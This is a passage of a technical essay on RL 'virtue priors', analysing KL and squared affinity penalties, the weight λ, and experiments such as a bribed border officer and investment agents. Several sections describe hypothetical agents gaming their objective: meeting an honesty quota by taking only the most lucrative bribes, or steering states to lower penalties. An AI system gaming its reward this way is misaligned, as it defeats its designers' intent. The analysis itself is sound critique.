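A ban suits acts such as theft, for which Aristotle allowed no mean, and a prior of zero under KL expresses a ban better than any finite penalty could. But the neural networks in these experiments compute probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every action at least a tiny probability, so the KL penalty would be infinite from the first step. The designer can remove the forbidden action from the agent's options, which makes the penalty on it redundant, or replace the zero with a small number, which makes the penalty finite, so that a large enough reward can outweigh it. With a prior of 0.001 on accepting, the officer takes half of all bribes once they are worth 6.9λ. With a prior of one in a million, the figure is 13.8λ. Each additional zero after the decimal point adds only about 2.3λ.

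The direction of the divergence also matters when an action has zero probability. KL measured from prior to policy would not directly penalise actions that the prior excludes, but it would become infinite if the policy dropped an action that the prior includes. With the 5% prior, an officer who stopped taking bribes altogether would receive an infinite penalty.

### A penalty on each decision or on the average

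Training involves thousands of decisions. A program can penalise each one and average the penalties, or average the decisions and penalise the result.

Maree and Omlin's first paper contains both versions of the penalty. Their objective penalises the action probabilities for each observation separately. Their pseudocode draws a random batch of 256 stored time steps and places a bar over the action probabilities inside the square. The paper doesn't define the bar, but the same mark appears over the batch's estimated returns, where the calculation needs a single number, so it must mean an average over the batch. The program therefore appears to average before squaring. Their companion paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management* (2022), supports this reading by describing the penalty as the gap between the prior and "the observed action distribution".

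For honesty, it matters a great deal whether the differences from the prior are averaged before or after squaring, because a penalty on the average works as a quota. Suppose tempting bribes make up 5% of cases and the rest are too small to be worth taking. An officer who accepts every tempting bribe and refuses all the others has an average acceptance rate of 5%. This matches the prior, so the penalty is zero however large λ is. If each decision carried its own penalty, the officer would incur 0.9025 in every tempting case and 0.0025 in every other, for an average of 0.0475, and a large λ would bring the acceptance rate in tempting cases down toward 5%.

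The gap between the two versions has a simple form. Writing p_s for the probability of accepting in situation s,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p_s - 0.05)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[p_s] - 0.05\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_s)$$

The left side is the penalty on each decision, and the first term on the right is the penalty on the average. The second term is the variance, which measures how much the officer's conduct changes from case to case. A quota does not include the variance. An officer whose honesty depends on the size of the bribe has a high variance, and a virtue prior should discourage that kind of dependence on incentives.

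Batch size also affects the result. In a batch of one, the average is the decision itself, so the quota disappears and the officer's expected penalty is 0.0475. In random batches of 256, the share of tempting cases varies only slightly, so the expected penalty falls to about 0.0002. Engineers usually choose batch size for speed and stability, but here it also helps determine whether the officer can use the quota for the most lucrative bribes.

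The investment results look as if the penalty acted as a quota on the agent's average allocation rather than on each month's. The conscientiousness agent's prior put 0.07 on savings, 0.28 on property and 0.65 on mortgage repayments. According to Maree and Omlin, the trained agent at first bought only property and later switched to paying off the mortgage. A month spent entirely on property has a squared penalty of about 0.19, and a month spent entirely on the mortgage about 0.04. A penalty computed each month could therefore never average less than about 0.04. If 30% of the months went to property and 70% to the mortgage, a penalty on the average allocation would be below 0.002. In the investment study, Maree and Omlin show the penalty in a typical training run falling to roughly zero within 100 to 200 steps. This fits a quota, but they do not name the agent in that run, so the evidence is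 only suggestive.

A quota is fine for investments or a van's share of right turns. A customer who wants 28% in property, for example, probably cares about the whole portfolio and not about each month's purchase. But a quota for honesty lets an officer choose the bribes that pay best, within that quota. To prevent this, the penalty has to compare the policy with the prior in each state. Switching to KL would not help if the program still averaged the probabilities before calculating the divergence. An experimenter also cannot detect the problem from overall action frequencies, because they are the same for the selective officer and one who accepts 5% of bribes at random.

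### The KL penalty as a reward

Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence separates the penalty into two familiar parts:

$$-\lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_0(a)\right] + \lambda H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The first part is an extra reward of λ log π0(a) each time the agent takes action a, which is higher for actions that the prior favours. The second is λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, so the KL penalty also rewards unpredictability.

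In the bribe example, the extra reward is −3.00λ for accepting and −0.05λ for refusing. At λ = 1, accepting a bribe worth 1 gives a total reward of −2.00, while refusing gives −0.05, so an agent with no entropy bonus would never accept. If λ fell below 0.34, that agent would always accept, because the bribe would be worth more than the 2.95λ difference between the two extra rewards. The entropy bonus turns this sudden switch into the gradual rise in the table, and it is the only reason the officer takes 13% of bribes at λ = 1.

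Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) derived the same decomposition in *Residual Policy Gradient*, while studying how to adapt a trained robot to a new requirement without losing its old skills. They showed that if the prior is the best policy for some unknown reward plus an entropy bonus with the same weight as the KL penalty, training with the penalty optimises the agent for the sum of the unknown reward and the new one. Any hand-written virtue prior without zeros meets this condition. Setting the task reward to zero in the solution above shows that such a prior is the best policy for the reward λ log π0 with an entropy bonus of weight λ, so writing a virtue as probabilities amounts to writing a reward.

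The two parts can have different weights. Wang and colleagues tested separate weights on three simulated robots. For a four-legged one, they kept the entropy weight at 0.0001 and raised the weight on the prior to 0.01. The combined score on the old and new tasks rose from about 4,000 with an ordinary KL penalty to about 5,600. For a two-legged runner, the difference was small. For a one-legged hopper, separate weights again beat KL, but both scored lower than the robot with no further training. Their priors were skilled at the old task, unlike a virtue prior, so these scores are a poor guide to the scores a virtue prior would produce.

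Separate weights could still be useful for virtue. In the border example, the officer accepts 13% of bribes under an ordinary KL penalty at λ = 1. Keeping a weight of 1 on the reward part but lowering the entropy weight to 0.25 reduces acceptance to about 0.04%, far below the prior's 5%. The designer could then write a prior that leans toward honesty without the officer treating the 5% as a target. But the prior's numbers would no longer match how often the officer takes bribes, even when bribes are worth nothing, and that match is much of the reason to want a readable prior.

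The squared penalty splits in a similar way. When it applies to each decision, expanding the square gives, apart from a constant,

$$-\lambda L = \frac{2\lambda}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\pi_0(a)\right] - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_a \pi(a)^2$$

The first term again rewards actions that the prior favours, but in proportion to the prior probability instead of its logarithm. The second is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly, so it also rewards randomness. The first term gives a forbidden action a reward of zero instead of minus infinity, so the squared penalty can discourage such actions but not rule them out.

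### Does the method escape a single reward?

Supporters of virtue priors often present them as an alternative to putting everything into the reward. Vishwanath and colleagues worried that a reinforcement learner might just be a consequentialist, and wanted "something more besides the reward function" to motivate virtuous behaviour. Maree described the learned strategies as "partially decoupled" from reward and argued that the method avoids reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Vishwanath and Omlin called basic reinforcement learning "purely utilitarian". They made the same complaint about an earlier agent, which had one reward function for reaching its destination and another for disposing of rubbish on the way, because its ethics came from the second reward function.

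The decomposition undermines most of this. An engineer could delete the KL penalty, add λ log π0(a) to the task reward, run a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, and train the same officer. The virtue prior is then a second reward function, like the one for disposing of rubbish. The penalty's only other contribution is a preference for randomness, which nobody has proposed as a virtue. A squared penalty on each decision is no better. A squared penalty on the average does differ from a reward on individual actions, but only because it creates the quota, and meeting a quota of honesty by refusing worthless bribes is a fairly clear case of reward hacking.

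It also brings the method closer to the approach it was meant to replace. *The Virtuous Machine* placed virtue inside the reward, and the main difficulty it identified was specifying exactly a "eudaimonic" reward signal, one that represents a flourishing life. A prior supplies one candidate, λ log π0, which is much more modest than flourishing but which a designer can write down.

A large enough task reward can outweigh the KL penalty for any action to which the prior gives a positive probability. The exception is an action with zero prior probability, because the penalty then includes the logarithm of zero and is infinite, so no finite reward can outweigh it.

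Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that if ethical guidance must be reduced to a single number, the cause may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning rather than a fault of particular algorithms. A KL penalty with a fixed λ already makes this reduction. They object to composite rewards because moral goals lack a common scale and the result depends on how the designer scales them. This objection applies equally to λ.

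Defenders still have two good replies. One is that an objective can be scalar without being utilitarian. A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences, whereas λ log π0(a) depends on the act itself. The officer receives the same penalty for accepting a bribe whether the money feeds a child or pays for drink. A single number can therefore reflect both how the agent acts and what follows. This supports the claim that the method is not purely utilitarian, but not the claim that it does without a second reward.

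The other reply concerns the algorithm, and it is stronger than the arguments in the affinity papers. Maree and Omlin used programs in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates future returns. The critic learns from the task reward alone. The penalty affects only the actor's updates, so the agent conforms in the present state without planning around the penalties it will face later. An extra reward in the usual sense would also affect the critic's estimates.

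Leaving the penalty out of the critic could prevent one form of gaming when the prior depends on the state. In the earlier example, the prior allows 5% of bribes when the family is well and 80% when a relative is dying. Under KL, the penalty for always accepting is 3.0λ in the first state and only 0.22λ in the second. An agent that planned around future penalties would therefore have a reason to let the relative get worse. An agent whose critic ignores the penalty lacks that reason, though the task reward may supply others.

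The same short-sightedness has a drawback. A person who knows that bribes are hard to resist may ask for a desk where nobody offers them. An agent that planned around its penalties could learn to do the same, since it would expect to be penalised at a desk where bribes are offered. Under Maree and Omlin's algorithm, the officer would choose the desk with the higher expected income, even if most of that income came from bribes.

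## The weight: how it sets the balance between reward and conformity

After choosing a prior and a penalty, a designer still has to choose the weight λ. In the bribe example, lowering λ from 5 to 0.25 under a KL penalty raised the officer's acceptance rate from 6% to 74%, so the officer earned more and conformed less. More generally, for any task and penalty, raising λ never increases the task reward or the distance from the prior, as long as training finds the exact best policy at each weight.

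### Comparing the best policies at two weights

Write R(π) for a policy's expected discounted task reward and D(π) for its penalty before multiplying by λ. Take a smaller weight λ₁ and a larger weight λ₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies at those weights. At λ₁, π₁ scores at least as well as π₂, and at λ₂ the reverse is true:

$$R(\pi_1) - \lambda_1 D(\pi_1) \;\ge\; R(\pi_2) - \lambda_1 D(\pi_2)$$

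$$R(\pi_2) - \lambda_2 D(\pi_2) \;\ge\; R(\pi_1) - \lambda_2 D(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)[D(π₁) − D(π₂)] ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, D(π₂) cannot exceed D(π₁). The first line then gives R(π₁) − R(π₂) ≥ λ₁[D(π₁) − D(π₂)] ≥ 0, so the policy for the larger weight earns no more reward than the policy for the smaller one.

The proof uses no special property of KL divergence, so it also covers the squared penalty. It requires the agent to maximise the whole objective exactly, which the affinity experiments could not ensure because neural network training usually stops short of the optimum. Maree and Omlin's algorithm also leaves the penalty out of the critic, so in a long task even a perfectly trained agent might not maximise R − λD. Published scores that rise and fall as λ grows are therefore compatible with the proof.

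D is also the only measure of conformity that the proof covers, and an independent moral score can get worse as λ rises. In the earlier case where likely detection makes a bribe worth −1, raising λ from 1 to 5 under KL brings the officer closer to the prior but increases the share of bribes accepted from about 2% to about 4%.

### The weight as a slope

The same two inequalities show what λ measures. If the two policies differ in divergence, rearranging gives

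$$\lambda_1 \;\le\; \frac{R(\pi_1) - R(\pi_2)}{D(\pi_1) - D(\pi_2)} \;\le\; \lambda_2$$

The fraction in the middle is the reward gained per unit of extra divergence. As the two weights move closer together, it must approach λ. On a graph of task reward against divergence, λ is therefore the slope of the trade-off curve at the point where the agent settles. At λ = 1, the officer will depart further from the prior only if the next small step earns at least one unit of reward per unit of divergence.

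The table gives points on the curve for a bribe worth 1 under the KL penalty.

| λ | Task reward | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.283 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 2.99 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the officer gains about 0.65 of reward per unit of divergence, but between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25 it gains only about 0.33. The curve is concave, flattening as the officer moves away from the prior.

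With many states, concavity is harder to establish because a change in policy also changes which states the agent visits. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a KL penalty weighted by how often the agent visits each state is not generally a convex function of the policy. It is convex as a function of the agent's state-action frequencies, the share of discounted time it spends in each state taking each action. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, proved the corresponding result for agents that maximise average reward per step.

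The curve never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points, because policies can be mixed. An officer could toss a coin on the first day and follow one of two policies for the rest of the job. The expected reward would be halfway between the rewards of the two policies. In a finite problem, some single policy has the same state-action frequencies as this mixture. In each state, that policy is an average of the original two, weighted by how often each visits the state. The KL divergence of an average is at most the average of the divergences, so the new policy gets the halfway reward with no more than the halfway divergence. The same argument holds for a squared penalty on each decision, because squared difference is also convex.

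This depends on weighting the penalty by the visits of the policy under evaluation. Maree and Omlin's program draws its batches from a store of past experience, so the visits of earlier versions of the agent partly weight the penalty. A small neural network may also be unable to represent the averaged policy. In either case the curve could have a dent. For example, suppose only three policies are available, with divergences 0, 1 and 2 and rewards 0, 0.3 and 1. The first policy is best when λ is above 0.5, and the third is best when λ is below 0.5. No weight selects the middle policy, even if the designer prefers it.

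Under a squared penalty, the curve can also stop abruptly. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) gives an example with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8 and a uniform prior, which makes its penalty proportional to the squared difference between policy and prior. At a weight of 0.1, the best policy always takes the better action, so lowering the weight further changes nothing. The penalised score is 1.05 but the task reward is 1.1, so anyone plotting a trade-off curve has to record the task reward separately.

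### Two bounds

A designer may want to know in advance how much reward a given λ could cost. Let π\* be the policy that earns the most task reward, R\*, and let π_λ be the best policy at weight λ. Because π_λ scores at least as well as π\* on the penalised objective,

$$R^* - R(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,[D(\pi^*) - D(\pi_\lambda)] \;\le\; \lambda\, D(\pi^*)$$

The reward lost is at most λ times the reward-optimal policy's divergence from the prior. Müller and Cayci give both versions of this bound. If several policies earn R\*, the one closest to the prior gives the tightest bound.

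A similar comparison with the prior limits the divergence. The prior has no penalty, so π_λ must score at least R(π0), which gives

$$D(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{R(\pi_\lambda) - R(\pi_0)}{\lambda} \;\le\; \frac{R^* - R(\pi_0)}{\lambda}$$

The divergence is at most the reward available from leaving the prior, divided by λ.

In the bribe example, always accepting has a divergence of 3.0 and earns 0.95 more than the prior. The first bound is useless at λ = 1, where it permits a loss of 3.0, because the officer has only 0.95 to lose. At λ = 0.25 it permits a loss of 0.75, and the actual loss is 0.26. The second bound is useless at λ = 0.25, where it permits a divergence of 3.8, more than that of always accepting. At λ = 1 it permits a divergence of 0.95, which corresponds to accepting 54% of bribes. The actual divergence is 0.043, and the officer accepts 13%.

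The two bounds are never informative at the same weight. Here the first is informative only below λ = 0.32 and the second only above it. In general, this threshold is the total available gain divided by the divergence of the reward-optimal policy, which is the average slope of the whole curve. A designer therefore can't use these bounds to guarantee both high reward and close conformity.

A designer who relied on the second bound would also choose a far larger weight than necessary. Guaranteeing that the officer accepts at most 10% of bribes takes a λ of about 46 under the bound, but only 1.34 under the exact solution. The version that uses the reward the policy actually gains is much tighter, overstating the divergence by a factor of about two at large weights, but the designer can calculate it only after training.

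The first bound is loose at small weights because it shrinks in proportion to λ, whereas Müller and Cayci prove that the true loss shrinks exponentially in 1/λ. Halving λ from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the bound from 0.30 to 0.15, but it cuts the officer's true loss from about 9 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100 million. Lowering λ therefore improves task reward but makes the officer less honest, since the officer's refusals disappear at the same rate as the loss.

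Even a very small weight is useful. Müller and Cayci show that as λ approaches zero, the policy approaches the reward-optimal policy closest to the prior. If the expected fine exactly cancels the value of a bribe, an officer trained on reward alone has no reason to prefer either action. With any positive λ, the officer follows the prior and refuses 95% of the time, without losing any expected income.

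Both bounds apply to an average over the states the agent visits. If 1% of decisions involve a tempting bribe, an officer who accepts every one and otherwise follows the prior has an average divergence of 0.03. A low average divergence therefore can't rule out complete corruption in rare cases.

### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

Doubling every reward turns the objective into 2R − λD, which equals 2[R − (λ/2)D], so the best policy is the same as with the original rewards and a weight of λ/2. An engineer who switches the officer's salary from dollars to cents has to multiply λ by 100 to keep the officer's conduct the same. Maree and Omlin used λ = 2 both for an agent moving around a grid and for agents investing money, but the rewards in those tasks measure different things, so the penalty was not necessarily equally strict.

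A penalty can have little effect when the rewards are large. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged robot, the KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, while rewards over an episode ran into the thousands. Although the penalty applied throughout, the agent lost almost all of the prior policy's skill at the old task, where its reward fell from 4,581 to 369. Its reward for the new task rose from about 294 to 3,651.

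Long tasks cause a related difficulty, because the penalty on a decision applies once but the benefits may last. Suppose accepting a single bribe secures a promotion that pays 1 more per day from the next day on. With γ = 0.9 the promotion is worth 9, and with γ = 0.99 it is worth 99. At λ = 5 under KL, the officer accepts 6% of one-off bribes worth 1, but 24% of offers worth 9 and almost all offers worth 99. The last two cases differ only in the discount factor.

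Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, shows how fast the weight λ might have to grow as the agent plans further ahead. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which the agent plans, and let each reward lie between 0 and 1. Liu proves that the prior scores at most H³/(8λ) below the best policy on the penalised objective. This gap also equals λ times the discounted total divergence from the prior to the best policy (the reverse of the usual direction), so the average divergence per step is at most H²/(8λ²). Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises H from 10 to 100, so λ has to be ten times as large to keep the same bound.

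This is a worst case. If each day brings a separate bribe with no later effects, the officer faces the same choice every day, and the same λ works for a job of any length. The λ needed depends on the gap in long-term value between the tempting action and the virtuous one.

A designer also has to check whether the program sums or averages each term. Müller and Cayci average both reward and penalty per step, and Liu uses discounted sums for both, so a given λ sets the same balance in the two papers. A program that sums the rewards but averages the penalty in effect divides λ by H. At γ = 0.99, a weight of 100 in such a program is no stricter than a weight of 1 in Liu's objective.

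For these reasons, it is safer to describe a weight by the conduct it produces. With two actions and a KL penalty, an officer whose prior probability of accepting is q will accept a bribe of value r with probability p when

$$\lambda = \frac{r}{\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}}$$

For a prior of 5% and a target of 10%, this gives λ ≈ 1.34 when r = 1 and λ ≈ 2.68 when r = 2. In a real task the designer would have to estimate r, including any long-term effects.

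### What happens when the bribe grows

A weight chosen for one size of bribe also determines how the officer responds to every other size. Suppose the designer sets λ so that the officer accepts a bribe of 1 10% of the time, which requires λ ≈ 1.34 under KL and λ = 10 under the squared penalty. The officer sees the size of each bribe, and the penalty applies to each decision separately.

| Size of bribe | Acceptance under KL | Acceptance under the squared penalty |
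|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% |
| 5 | 69% | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 55% |
| 19 | nearly 100% | 100% |

Each extra unit of bribe multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 2.1 under the KL penalty, while under the squared penalty it adds five percentage points to the probability of acceptance until the officer accepts everything. The two officers behave almost identically for bribes of up to 1 unit, so a designer who tested only small bribes could not tell them apart. The KL officer starts taking more than half of the bribes once they are worth 3.9 units, and the squared-penalty officer does so once they are worth 9.

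This qualifies the earlier point that KL seems closer to ordinary moral judgement. When the weights are matched on a small bribe, a large bribe overcomes the KL penalty sooner than the squared penalty. The marginal KL penalty rises steeply near the prior and then slowly until the officer almost always accepts, whereas the marginal squared penalty rises steadily throughout.

### Can a virtue have a price?

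Ghasemi and Crowley hold that a virtuous disposition persists when incentives change, and they recommend affinity penalties partly for that reason. The table is hard to reconcile with that recommendation. For any fixed λ, the officer's honesty depends on the size of the bribe, and anyone who knows λ and the prior can calculate the bribe that would corrupt the officer half the time. The objection is that an honest person's honesty would not depend on the bribe in this way.

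A trained policy may still persist in a weaker sense. If training has ended and the policy can't observe the size of the bribe, larger bribes will not change what the officer does. But this doesn't make the officer honest, and further training with the larger bribes would raise the acceptance rate.

One reply is that human virtue has limits too. Vishwanath and colleagues write that they want a machine that behaves as well as people do in a given context, not a morally perfect one, and they observe that people are not equally brave or honourable all the time. This is a reasonable engineering standard. An officer who refuses 90% of ordinary bribes may be better than many human officers, and the designer can increase λ to make the bribe needed to corrupt the officer as large as necessary. Under KL with the 5% prior, a bribe must be worth 2.9λ to corrupt the officer half the time, or about 290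 at λ = 100. If nobody at the border can offer that much, the officer's remaining corruptibility makes little practical difference.

But the reply does not show that the officer has a virtue, because the officer gives way for task reward and not for a good moral reason. When a person gives in to a large enough bribe, we normally call it a failure of honesty, and such failures don't become part of the virtue because they are common.

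Raising the weight also weakens the effect of fines. At λ = 134, the officer accepts a bribe of 100 only 10% of the time, but also accepts almost 5% of bribes that are sure to bring a net loss, because at that weight a fine of 1 has hardly any more influence than a bribe of 1. Under this method, a weight high enough to make the policy strongly resist temptation also makes it strongly resist any correction from the reward, including when the prior is too lenient.

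The better reply is to leave firm limits to a separate mechanism. Ghasemi and Crowley propose a "Deontic Guard", a filter that would enforce non-negotiable constraints before any virtue policy applies. The penalty would then handle only matters of degree, such as how generous to be, where it is less troubling that a large enough consideration can change the answer. But this concedes a lot, because the guard would handle the bribery case, which was the original illustration of a virtue prior.

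### The claim that regularisation is "never detrimental"

Vishwanath and colleagues write that policy regularisation speeds up learning and "is never detrimental to convergence". *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* makes nearly the same claim and cites two works for it. A reader might conclude that the penalty does not reduce task reward.

*A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) proves that an agent that alternates exact evaluation and exact improvement of its policy converges to the policy with the highest penalised value, provided that the number of actions is finite and the divergence from the prior is bounded. That policy may not earn the highest task reward. With a bribe of 1 and λ = 1, such an agent converges to an income of 0.13 although an income of 1 is available, and further training at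 that weight will not close the gap.

Neither of the cited works supports the stronger reading. In *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards*, Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) studied agents with different abilities that shared knowledge and received extra rewards for curiosity in a navigation task based on the video game *Doom*. They did not test a fixed prior over actions. They also warn that a bad balance between the curiosity reward and the task reward can produce undesired behaviour, and that transferring knowledge between agents can do harm.

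The other work, *Leverage the Average* by Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), is closer to the subject. They proved that KL regularisation makes an agent average its successive estimates of each action's value, so that errors partly cancel instead of building up. But their penalty keeps the agent near its own previous policy, which changes as the agent learns. Neu and colleagues show that an exact algorithm with this kind of penalty can still reach the reward-optimal policy through a series of small steps. A virtue prior is fixed, so it keeps pulling the agent back. Vieillard and colleagues add that some of their assumptions fail for neural networks, so they also ran experiments to cover that case.

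Even the narrow claim about convergence is too strong. Neu and colleagues argue that a 2016 policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus may converge to a bad solution or not converge at all, because its approximations can destroy the convexity that the theory relies on. According to Wang and colleagues, that method includes the bonus only for the current step, not in later returns. Maree and Omlin's algorithm treats its penalty in a similar way. The word "never" therefore needs an argument that the affinity papers don't contain, although this doesn't prove that affinity training will diverge.

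The claim is partly true. Müller and Cayci note that certain regularised methods converge exponentially fast, and the guaranteed rate improves as the weight grows. Liu shows that an agent able to sample any action in any state of a simulator can come within ε of the best penalised score using a number of samples proportional to 1/(λε) when ε is smaller than λ, compared with 1/ε² without a penalty. At λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the penalty reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100.

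The saving applies only to the penalised score. For a uniform prior, Liu calculates that coming within ε of the best *task reward* requires λ to be about ε/(H log A), where A is the number of actions. With λ this small, the data requirement goes back to 1/ε². When λ is very large, the prior is already close to the best penalised policy, so the agent needs no data.

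## What experiments found when agents were given affinities

Researchers have trained agents with an affinity penalty on a small grid, in household investment, in the border game, on a delivery round and in *Fog of Love*. The grid and investment experiments report results for one weight each, so they show how a prior changes behaviour but not how the change grows with λ. Most of the numerical results come from *Fog of Love*, including task reward at weights from 0.001 to 100,000.

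### A grid without left turns

Maree and Omlin trained their first agent to cross a six-by-six grid. The agent always started on the same square, the program placed a destination at random, and an episode ended on arrival or after 50 steps. The paper defines the reward as the distance to the destination, which would encourage the agent to stay away, so the program presumably used the negative of that distance. The prior was 0 for turning left, 0.6 for going straight and 0.4 for turning right, with λ = 2.

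After training, the agent reached a destination on its left by making a series of right turns, although a single left turn would have been quicker. When the destination was straight ahead, it did not turn at all. Maree and Omlin then trained two agents together, one with the same prior and one with its mirror image, and each agent used only the turn its prior allowed.

The evidence consists of seven example maps and a learning curve. Maree and Omlin trained no agent without the penalty and did not count the extra steps, so how much the detours hurt task performance is unknown. Maree's dissertation reprints three of the maps but lists the prior differently, as 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the routes fit either version equally well. The maps confirm that the agent avoided the action with zero probability, but not that it matched the other two frequencies.

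### Investors with personalities

In the investment study, Maree and Omlin gave each of their five personality agents 10,000 Norwegian kroner a month for 334 months, or 3.34 million in all. Each portfolio started with a property worth 2 million and a mortgage of the same size, and its growth followed historical prices. The task reward was the monthly change in the portfolio's value. Buying only stocks would have produced the highest possible final value, 27.7 million.

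| Agent | Stocks in the prior | Final value (million kroner) | Shortfall from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 100% | 27.7 | 0% |
| Openness | 84% | 22.4 | 19% |
| Agreeableness | 36% | 20.5 | 26% |
| Conscientiousness | 0% | 18.8 | 32% |
| Neuroticism | 12% | 16.4 | 41% |

All five agents had λ = 2, yet the shortfall ranged from nothing to 41%. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on how far the prior lies from the most profitable policy. The extraversion agent's prior happened to be that policy, so the agent lost nothing by conforming, and its penalty vanished within five training steps. The neuroticism agent did worst because its prior put 64% into savings accounts, which paid less interest than the mortgage charged.

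Maree and Omlin chose λ by trying several values but published results only for λ = 2. They also didn't report what an investor copying each prior exactly would have earned, so the table doesn't show how much the agents gained by learning. The agents did learn something about timing. *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?* reports that the agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings late in the period, as conventional advice recommends. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* later imitated the five agents with simpler statistical models and found that the age of the portfolio influenced their choices more than market indicators did.

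In a companion study, Maree and Omlin did compare agents with their own priors. For each of four bank customers, they trained one more agent to divide the customer's money among the five investors. The prior was the customer's personality profile, λ was 5, and the reward was a "satisfaction index" that measured how well the holdings suited that profile. They compared each agent with a mixture of the five investors in the proportions set by the prior, which is what an agent with an unlimited λ would choose.

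| Customer | Satisfaction, copying the prior | Satisfaction, trained agent | Portfolio, copying the prior (million kroner) | Portfolio, trained agent (million kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.1 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| B | 12.7 | 12.9 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| C | 17.8 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 22.7 |
| D | 14.5 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 23.8 |

Departing from the prior raised satisfaction by about a third for customer D but by only 2% to 7% for the others. For customers A and B, a designer could have copied the prior and skipped the training with almost no loss of satisfaction. Maree's dissertation describes the agents' final portfolios as close to the global optimum, although they were 14% to 25% below it. This shortfall is a poor measure of how much the penalty reduced the reward, since the agents were rewarded for satisfaction, not money.

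These results came from recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. When Maree and Omlin used ordinary feed-forward networks, the agents often did worse than the plain mixture. A perfectly trained agent never scores below its prior, so training must have failed in those runs. A low score in an affinity experiment may therefore reflect poor training rather than reward lost to conformity.

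The penalty may also make training easier. Maree describes earlier stock-trading agents, trained without an affinity penalty, that settled on a different strategy for each random starting point. Their trades did not move market prices, so the reward gave little indication of how to change the policy. An affinity penalty gives a clearer training signal because it depends directly on the agent's actions. This explanation is plausible, but the traders also had different tasks and rewards from the later investors, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

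### The border game and the delivery round

Ghasemi and Crowley report that in the 2024 border-game experiment, the trained officer chose the virtuous action more often as the penalty weight λ increased, approaching the prior's frequency at large weights. They also report that the penalty moved conduct toward the prior at different probabilities of arrest. The formula for a single decision predicts the same pattern when bribes are profitable, so the result suggests that training can find roughly the right policy in a small game. It does not show how much income the officer lost by acting honestly.

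When arrest is so likely that bribes lose money, a larger λ should make the officer less honest. If honesty rose with λ in this case, training had probably stopped before reaching the best policy.

Vishwanath and Omlin have since acknowledged that the game included only one moral dilemma and few actions. They also report that in the Manhattan delivery round, an agent could be given different affinities in different parts of the grid. This supports using state-dependent priors, although these affinities were only preferences for certain turns in certain streets, which are much simpler than virtues.

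### How *Fog of Love* works as an experiment

In the board game, each player receives an occupation and trait goals, and picks a feature they liked about the other. Occupations and features set the characters' starting levels. Both players answer each scene at the same time without knowing the other's goals, so a player can easily harm the relationship while pursuing their own.

Vishwanath and Omlin's program runs through 100 random scenes per episode and leaves out the chapters and the drama. A player gets +1 for each trait that moves toward its goal and −1 for each that moves away. The two agents learn together. Each has its own actor, and they share a critic that takes both agents' choices into account.

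In one example, the first player wants less gentleness and picks an option that lowers it by a point, while the second wants more curiosity and picks an option that raises it by a point. Each earns a reward of 1. But because they chose different options, each loses 3 points of satisfaction in this scene, when matching would have gained them 2. The reward doesn't include that loss, so an agent can keep earning reward while its relationship with the other player breaks down.

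Vishwanath and Omlin used three measures. The *success rate* is the share of a player's trait and satisfaction goals that the player meets. The *goal error* is the total distance between the player's final values and the missed goals. For example, a player with goals of gentleness 4, satisfaction 20 and sensitivity −5 might finish at 5, 4 and 2. The player meets one goal in three, for a success rate of 0.33, and misses the others by 16 and 7, for a goal error of 23. The *test score* is the average task reward over 200 test episodes.

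The table shows the main results. Where a row covers several pairs of agents, it gives the lowest and highest values.

| Prior | Success rate | Goal error | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.39 | 77.73 | 29.69 |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.57 | 26.38 | 34.79 |
| Each player favours a different option number | 0.36–0.49 | 34.16–48.84 | 38.1–44.8 |
| Both players favour the same option number | 0.52–0.69 | 15.67–25.48 | 15.1–31.7 |
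| Each player favours one virtue | 0.58–0.63 | 30.47–60.23 | 31.45–35.37 |
| Both players favour satisfaction, λ = 1000 | 0.65 | 13.13 | −8.02 |

Agents with trait virtues had λ = 5. In the four pairs with one virtue per player, the players met the goal for their assigned virtue 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for each trait in the baseline. Vishwanath and Omlin call this their most significant result. The large increase shows that the penalty can reliably direct an agent toward a chosen sub-goal in a highly random game. But the prior already contained information about that goal, so a high success rate was expected.

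### How much of the gain was moral?

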